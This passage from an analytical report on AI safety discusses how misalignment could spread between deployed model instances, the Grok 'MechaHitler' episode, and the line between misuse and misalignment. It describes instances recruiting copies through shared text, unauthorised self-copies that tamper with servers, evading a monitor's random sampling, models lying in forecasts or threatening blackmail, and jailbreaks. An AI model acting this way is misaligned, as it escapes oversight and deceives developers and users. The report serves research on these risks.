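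The argument begins with a model that is well behaved in nearly all contexts. During deployment, one instance receives an unusual input, such as a particularly ambitious real-world task, and adopts an ambitious long-term goal. Such a goal gives the instance a reason to recruit others, because more instances can do more work towards it. Redwood Research describes several ways in which this could happen:

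- The instance leaves text in a shared codebase or on the internet, and other instances that read it continue the behaviour.
- It starts an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, which alters the system prompts or memory files of other instances.
- Such a copy tampers with the servers that run the model and changes the model's internal activity directly.

The first of these doesn't require a plan, because models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their context. A small version of this happened within one task in the AISI test, when Mythos 5's own notes carried its mistaken account of the target into later contexts.

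A model that acquires a harmful goal during deployment doesn't have to hide it through training and testing, as a model that had the goal from the beginning would. Redwood Research therefore expects this danger to arise at a lower level of capability. A clean assessment before release would be accurate about the model's motivations at that point but would not show how they might change.

Anthropic had already argued in the February report that an instance that came across a triggering text would be very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within a single context. To spread its goal to other instances, it would have to send plain text through channels that people or automated monitors read. If the text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably notice, and most pathways to catastrophe would take at least that long to become irreversible.

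If a monitor checks a random 10% of prompts, the chance that it checks none of 100 affected prompts is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, but the chance that it checks none of five is 59%. Sampling is therefore very likely to catch a widespread problem, provided that the monitor recognises it, but can easily miss a small one. An instance that needed to influence only a few well-placed others would have a fair chance of escaping the sample.

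Anthropic returned to the subject in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research calls that analysis largely good and agrees that the model was not careful or strategic enough to spread a goal without someone noticing fairly quickly. But Redwood expects this limitation to disappear soon, and doubts two other arguments for reassurance. One is that no such spread occurred in earlier deployments, which becomes less reassuring as capabilities grow. The other is that an unplanned attempt would probably come at a bad moment and fail. Redwood replies that a model may not try until it encounters a good opportunity, so attempts could cluster when they are most likely to work.

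Redwood also complains that the April report did not use its discussion of spread in its overall assessment of risk. Redwood suggests adding spread as a separate pathway and assessing whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout deployment. The eight pathways in the August report do not include one for spread.

An adversarial user could make spread easier by doing the hardest parts himself. He could search for a triggering context in private, then post it where many agents will read it, such as in a public code project. The agents would not need a long-term goal or a plan for recruiting others. Ordinary users' agents would also encounter the context, so one person's attack would raise the natural rate for everyone.

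### Grok in July 2025

Redwood Research gives Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as its example of spread in a real product. For a period in July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X called itself "MechaHitler". Redwood describes this as a stray character trait that spread through the internet during deployment.

xAI's own explanation, posted a few days later, puts the emphasis elsewhere. The company blamed an update to the code around the bot, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. For about 16 hours, the update brought back old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions made the bot follow users' posts even when the posts contained extremist views.

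On this account, the developer and users together produced the context. The developer's system prompt made Grok imitate surrounding posts, and users supplied harmful ones. Some of these users may have been trying to provoke Grok, while others were extremists having a conversation. The system prompt made a bad persona much easier to reach, because anyone who could post on X could now help shape Grok's persona.

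The two explanations are partly compatible. Grok's replies were public, so users could quote them in new posts and other instances could read them, which would be spread in Redwood's sense. But xAI's account doesn't require spread, since instances given the same instructions and similar posts could have adopted the same persona independently. To distinguish the two, we would need to know how often Grok adopted the persona in threads that hadn't already mentioned it.

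The Grok episode is therefore weak evidence that misalignment passes from one instance to another. It is better evidence that changing a system prompt can make a deployed model misbehave in many conversations at once, after any pre-release tests have ended. Comparisons with the sabotage that Redwood fears are also limited, because Grok had no apparent long-term goal to spread and it misbehaved in public, where people noticed at once.

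### Other developers' reports

Redwood Research also reviewed other companies' publications about particular models. Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model came closest to Anthropic's approach because it combined the evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of the model, but it did not discuss spread during deployment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported much relevant evidence, such as on monitoring, but had no substantive analysis of that risk. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's for Grok 4.1 also had none. Google, OpenAI and xAI have all released newer models since.

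Shah and colleagues' safety strategy for Google DeepMind sorts risks by who the adversary is, whereas Anthropic's August formula sorts misalignment by how widely it occurs and whether anyone knows about it. Attacking users clearly fall under misuse in DeepMind's scheme, but the scheme does not distinguish a model that is hostile everywhere from one that is hostile in a single context. Anthropic's formula makes that distinction but has no clear category for attacking users. A developer could combine the two by estimating the harm from each kind of misalignment twice, once for ordinary traffic and once for users trying to trigger it.

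## Whether misuse and misalignment should be kept apart

Estimating the harm from attackers separately from the harm in ordinary traffic leaves open what to call a failure that an attacker provokes. Some people want to keep misuse and misalignment apart, others would drop the distinction, and those who keep it disagree about where to draw the line.

### The case for two categories

In the early days of ChatGPT, users competed to make it explain bomb-making or print offensive words, and some critics called the results alignment failures. A contributor to an online forum on AI safety objected that these tricks were misuse, because users had engineered the bad output, whereas a misaligned model would pursue something unintended without such help. On this view, a prompt trick even aligns the model in a small way, because it gets a capable but unwilling system to do what the user wants. The contributor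 also thought the critics were setting an unusually high standard, since nobody expects a kitchen knife to stop working for someone with bad intentions, or considers a grandmother a danger to humanity because she fell for a con artist.

Others in the discussion replied that it depends on how hard the con artist has to work. A grandmother who turns violent only when drugged isn't a violent person, but one who turns violent at a mild insult is. This makes misalignment a matter of degree, which we could measure by the effort an attacker needs. By that measure, the persona prompts that usually worked on three open models look more like the insult than the drug, although writing them took some effort.

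Another reply was that chatbots need the standards we apply to software, because anonymous attackers can try every trick they know. Whether a model is misaligned also depends on whose wishes we compare it with. A chatbot that gives a bomb-maker instructions is doing what he wants, but it is going against the wishes of the company that trained it to refuse. *The Alignment Problem In Context* (2023) argues that the alignment problem applies to any system flexible enough to be worth steering towards a set of norms, including ordinary language models. If so, a chatbot that people can easily talk out of its rules has an alignment problem even if it has no aims of its own.

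The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, and whose intentions count depends on the context. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them, which nobody had intended. In the forum discussion, someone who mostly agreed with the objection made an exception for similar outbursts by Microsoft's Bing Chat. The users hadn't designed their messages to provoke the outbursts, and neither they nor Microsoft seemed to want them.

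Shah and colleagues keep the categories apart for a more practical reason. They group risks by which safeguards would help, and they expect a hostile person to require different safeguards from a hostile AI system. To stop people, a developer can restrict dangerous abilities to vetted users, watch for suspicious requests and protect the model's weights from theft. To deal with a misaligned model, the developer can supervise training better, train on a wider range of situations and limit the model's access as it would for an untrusted employee. If a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it steal its own weights, Shah and colleagues would use both sets of safeguards.

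The definitions of misuse and misalignment overlap even in much simpler cases. A model that knowingly writes malware for a criminal is being misused, because the user instructs it to cause harm against the developer's wishes. It is also misaligned, because it knowingly causes that harm.

Shah and colleagues' more precise definition doesn't remove the overlap. It counts harmful behaviour as misaligned if it happens for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers wouldn't endorse. Intrinsic reasons are factors the system could in principle predict because they are present in the model or its training. A factor qualifies if researchers could train a detector to read it from the model's internal activity. *Extrinsic reasons* lie in the outside world. If a chatbot jokes about death with someone it hasn't been told is at a funeral, the harm is a mistake.

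A false claim of permission is often an extrinsic reason, because the model can't see who owns a server. But the persona features and the drift away from the assistant described earlier are inside the model, and researchers have measured both with jailbreaks. On this definition, a jailbreak that works through them would reveal misalignment, while the forum contributor would call it misuse.

The meaning of "misuse" varies too. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also divides risks by whether anyone intends the harm, but it uses "misuse" for both intended and unintended harm. One of its examples is a person who innocently relies on a model's wrong medical advice.

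### Misaligned coalitions

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by giving them a goal and leaving them to pursue it. After that first instruction, an agent may act just as it would if it had adopted the goal by itself.

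Ngo's technical argument is that work against one problem usually has a close counterpart in work against the other.

| Work against misalignment | Counterpart in work against misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitoring what AI systems do | Monitoring what users do with them |
| Detecting a model that behaves well until it switches to another plan | Detecting a planted backdoor |
| Stopping AI systems from sending each other hidden messages | Stopping jailbreaks |

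In the last row, both problems involve an input that makes a model misbehave, and only the sender differs. The trigger experiments described earlier support the second row, because ordinary test questions failed to reveal a bad persona whether researchers had planted its trigger or it had arisen as a side effect of training.

He argues that, for governance, which people or systems are involved matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. If terrorists are the main biological threat, freely available models look dangerous. If the main threat is governments, which will have advanced AI anyway, freely available models might help the defenders. Similarly, a misaligned model on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

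Ngo therefore defines a *misaligned coalition* as a group of humans and AI systems that is trying to grab power illegitimately. It might be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He argues that others can usually tackle it without knowing who is in charge, which its members may not know themselves. He would pay more attention to the coalition's size, because spreading AI widely creates a risk of small coalitions, while concentrating it creates a risk of large ones.

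*AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about small groups using AI to seize power, supports him on the largest threats. It argues that an AI system could seize power for itself in most of the same ways, and that many of the same safeguards would apply. One is an audit to check whether someone has made a model secretly loyal to themselves. Such a model would be hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment, because it has a hidden aim that a person gave it in order to misuse it.

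Misuse and misalignment overlap less in the everyday running of a product. A filter for harmful requests can miss misbehaviour that no user prompted, even if the same tools monitor both users and models. The remedies also differ, because a developer can retrain only the model, and the threat of prison may deter only the user.

Progress on one problem can also make the other worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques increase the risk of misuse, by an amount that depends on the technique and on who could misuse the system. A model that always did what its user wanted would never be misaligned with that user, but it would also help criminals. In current products, alignment training often reduces misuse instead. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that it will often make an agent refuse a malicious user, who may then try to jailbreak it. Whether the two goals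 conflict depends on whose wishes the developer trains the model to follow, and that conflict is hard to discuss if we use one word for both problems.

Ngo's definition also covers only attempts to grab power. It leaves out most of the failures in earlier sections, such as insider trading advice and the chatbot that endorsed a simulated user's hints at suicide. But it does include a company that deliberately uses its own model to seize power. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, this would be neither misuse nor misalignment, because they define each as harm against the developer's wishes.

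### Looking for bad contexts that are not jailbreaks

*Eliciting bad contexts*, a post on the Alignment Forum, takes a middle position, treating jailbreaks as different from genuine misbehaviour but accepting that the difference is hard to define. It considers an agent that behaves well in context A but would behave maliciously in a related context B, for example by inserting a backdoor into code. In a sense the agent "knows" about B, because it could tell us if it were honest. The problem is to build a method that starts from A and finds B before the agent misbehaves.

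Testers can easily check a candidate for B by running the model and reading the output. Finding one is much harder, and the post suggests it will probably require access to the model's inner workings. One participant in the discussion doubted that models store a list of situations in which they would behave badly. A model may have to reason through a situation before it "decides", in which case there is no list to extract.

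Another participant objected that, with enough optimisation, people can make any language model say almost anything. A model converts each word fragment of its input into a long list of numbers. According to an estimate cited in the discussion, someone who can choose the numbers at a single position has a 50% chance of dictating about 124 fragments of output. Attackers who have to use real text have less control, but they can still dictate output. If a model counts as aligned only when no context produces bad output, then no model is aligned and the term is useless.

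The same participant suggested looking at how long the bad behaviour lasts. A model forced to print one bad phrase is only briefly in a context where it behaves badly, whereas a model carrying out a plan to take over would stay in such contexts for many steps.

The reply was that a strong jailbreak could also push a well-meaning model into sustained misbehaviour, but that it still makes sense to ask whether the model is likely to end up there "of its own accord, under nonadversarial distributions of inputs". In this report's terms, a well-meaning model has a very low natural rate of sustained misbehaviour, even if the attacker's success rate is high.

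This reply needs a way to separate adversarial inputs from the rest, and participants suggested two. The first was to consider only plausible text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 715 tasks for methods that search for fluent inputs with a chosen effect on a model. It measures fluency by how predictable the text is to a language model, which had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings on a sample. Existing methods that used a model's inner workings tended to produce text that wasn't fluent enough. In one task, the search inserted near-gibberish about a fever, which made the model more likely to call a politician's healthcare plan "rash", as intended.

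A fluency test can remove text like that, but it would miss the persona prompts, moral dilemmas and false claims of permission in earlier sections, which are all ordinary prose. It can also remove text that a tester would want to find. Some of the models in *ContextBench* had been trained to drop their refusals when they saw a password, and some of the passwords were unreadable.

The second suggestion was to look for scenarios that the model finds believable and reasons about as it would in real life. This excludes obvious games, but it doesn't exclude believable scenarios written by a user who lies well.

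Both suggestions rely on the text, but whether a text is a jailbreak depends on why somebody wrote it. Suppose a bank's risk officer tells a forecasting model that an honest report would start a run on the bank. This resembles the invented scenario in which all five models tested understated a risk. A dishonest officer might write the sentence to get a lower figure to show the regulator, while an honest one might write it because it is true. The context is a jailbreak only in the first case, though the model gives the same false figure in both. A tester searching for failures also writes the sentence to make the model misbehave, so on a strict definition every bad context a tester produced would be a jailbreak.

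One solution is to ignore why this particular prompt exists and ask how often similar prompts occur in natural traffic. Counting identical prompts wouldn't work, because nearly every long prompt is unique. Anthropic has developed a method along these lines called *abstractive red-teaming*, which searches for categories of query, described in plain language, in which a model misbehaves. One category could be "forecasts that might start a panic", and a developer could estimate its share of traffic. The category "forecasts" would be too broad, because it would mix the failures with thousands of harmless requests, and a description that fitted only one prompt would be too narrow for the developer to learn anything about ordinary users.

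### Three criteria and two cases

We can compare three ways of sorting failures by applying them to two cases. In the first, an example of harmful compliance, a user gets Qwen to play a broker and asks it for help with insider trading. In the second, an example of induced misalignment, the dishonest bank officer mentions the danger of a run but never asks for a false figure, and the model reports a much lower risk than it estimated.

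One criterion is where the harmful aim came from. In the broker case, it came from the user, so this is misuse. In the bank case, the officer and the model both had a harmful aim. The officer wanted to mislead the regulator, and the model chose to lie for its own reason. This criterion is close to how we judge people, but investigators can't tell what an officer wanted just by reading a log of what he typed. It is also unclear whether the aim came from the user or the model when a persona gives the model an aim without naming any harmful act, as with the quizmaster who had a grudge.

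*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses a more observable test. Its coding rules compare the use that led to the harm with what the provider evidently offers the system for. Using a system to cause harm counts as misuse even if the system worked as designed, while harm from its errors in normal use does not. The broker case is clearly misuse under these rules, but a request for a bank forecast looks like normal use unless the person coding the incident learns what the officer was trying to do.

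Whether the model would have helped without the attacker depends on what we imagine removing, but both versions point to misuse. If we remove the broker persona and keep the harmful question, the earlier tests suggest that the model would rarely help, and if we remove the user, nobody asks the question.

If we replace the dishonest officer with an honest one who types the same words, the model still lies. If we also remove the sentence about the run, the model would probably give its real estimate. So the verdict depends on how often honest users mention such dangers. If they often do, the failure would have happened anyway, which points to misalignment. If they almost never do, this criterion points to misuse, even though the model chose to lie. The verdict could change when the developer signs up more banks, even if the model stays the same.

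Classifying these cases by which remedy works points to both misuse and misalignment, because measures against the user and changes to the model each help. Banning the would-be insider trader stops him until he opens another account, but doesn't stop the next person with the same prompt. Restricting access to vetted customers would exclude more such people, but it is a drastic step for a general chatbot. Activation capping, which changes the model, made persona jailbreaks succeed less often.

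In the bank case, banning the dishonest officer leaves the honest one with a false forecast. Vetting customers doesn't help either, because a respectable bank can cause the same failure. The developer has to change the model. Training on examples of an assistant explaining its values worked against blackmail and might help here, though nobody has shown that it would work on forecasts.

| Criterion | Insider-trading broker | Understated bank forecast |
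|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful aim | Misuse | Both |
| Would it happen without the attacker? | Misuse | Depends on what honest users write |
| Which remedy works? | Both | Misalignment |

The third criterion is the most useful to a developer deciding what to do next, but it makes a poor definition because it depends on the state of the technology. If someone invented a training method that stopped every jailbreak, all past jailbreaks would become cases of misalignment. The second criterion is right for predicting harm to ordinary users, and the first for assigning blame.

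The disagreements become less troublesome if misuse and misalignment are answers to separate questions: whether a person used the system for a harmful purpose, and whether the model acted on an aim or disposition its developer didn't intend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes misuse and misalignment as distinguishable mechanisms that can coexist. The dishonest officer's case involves both. The honest officer's case involves only misalignment, and there is only misuse when a criminal fully deceives a well-behaved model. The broker case also involves both, because the developer didn't intend the model to drop its rules whenever it plays a character. The forum contributor would object that nearly every successful jailbreak then counts as misalignment. That is true, but we can still judge how serious the misalignment is by how easily the jailbreak works.

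### Who should answer for the harm

If jailbreaks are simply misuse, the attacker should answer for the harm, and the developer is much like a knife manufacturer. Even then, as someone in the forum discussion pointed out, laws restrict who can buy knives and carry them in public. The developer's share of responsibility should also depend on what the model contributed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the central question about misuse is how much AI assistance changes what a particular person can do. A model that repeats public information adds little compared with one that runs most of a hacking campaign.

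The label can also distract from what a company knew. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that the older term "accident" makes a harm sound unforeseeable and that "misuse" suggests a supervillain, whereas most people who create serious risks are just selfish enough to accept them for a large personal benefit. A company that releases a model knowing that a common persona prompt defeats its safeguards fits neither description. Calling everything misalignment, however, could let an attacker blame the model for a result he worked hard to get.

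Ngo's proposal would hold the whole coalition responsible, but a model has no money, so a court still has to divide the damages among the coalition's human members. Who was in charge matters a great deal to that division.

The law is unsettled even when no attacker is involved. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on their own. Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) described that question as untested. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes that would make AI companies liable for what their systems do.

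Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply an existing rule of American law to advanced AI. Under that rule, someone who conducts an ultrahazardous activity, such as blasting with explosives, generally has to pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. Porcaro mentions both the OpenAI attacks and the state-sponsored hackers who used Claude. If courts applied the rule to both, victims would have much less need to prove whether the model or a user had the harmful aim. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for liability without fault, but warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. The concern about open-source AI is greatest for misuse, because a developer that has given its model away can't ban a user or retrain the copies.

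Some US senators from both parties want AI makers and users to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The article's summary describes this as liability for misuse, although its main example is attacks by rogue agents.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling by a German court that Google is liable for its AI search summaries, which the court regarded as an expression of the company's business. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers. The case involved ordinary use, and the same reasoning would fit the honest bank officer, who asked a normal question and got a false answer. An answer is harder to treat as the company's own expression when a user has spent an hour manipulating the model to get it.

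### Which rate to report

The forum contributor's view implies that the natural rate measures alignment, while the attacker's success rate measures protection against misuse. Shah and colleagues would test for both problems, but one of their tests for misalignment borrows directly from misuse testing. In a *control evaluation*, testers prompt or fine-tune a model to try to cause harm and see how far it gets past the safeguards. This fits Ngo's claim that the technical work overlaps. His own proposal would instead call for separate estimates for a lone criminal, a company and a state, because each can reach different contexts. *Eliciting bad contexts* would have testers search for contexts where the model misbehaves, as attackers do, but then ask how likely the model is to reach them in non-adversarial use.

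An evaluator who reports only the natural rate leaves out the danger that attackers pose, as the worked example at the beginning showed. Reporting only the attacker's success rate, and calling it misuse, can also mislead. CSIS observes that policymakers have started to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment. They might therefore take a high success rate as a reason to police users, even if many of the failures were lies that no user had asked for.

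It would therefore help to report both rates for each behaviour, and to sort the successful attacks by what the user requested. Suppose attackers succeed in 300 of 1,000 attempts against each of two models. The first model does what the attacker asked in 290 of those cases and chooses a harmful act by itself in 10. The second does what the attacker asked in 100 and chooses a harmful act by itself in 200. The attackers' success rate is the same for both, but the second model is more worrying for honest users who happen to create similar contexts.

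Evaluators can check this by deleting any request for harm from a successful attack, or replacing a false statement with a true one, and running the model again. If the model still does harm, an honest user could set off the same failure. The corrections given to Mythos 5 about the maintainer it was attacking were a test of this kind.

In the bank case, the same measurement is used to calculate both rates. Suppose the model understates the risk in 80% of forecasts when the request mentions a possible panic, and that one in 10,000 forecast requests from ordinary users mentions one. A dishonest officer who knows about the weakness then succeeds 80% of the time, while the natural rate from this cause is 8 in 100,000 forecasts. An outside evaluator can measure the 80% with only access to the model. Estimating the natural rate also requires records of what ordinary users ask, which usually only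 the developer has.
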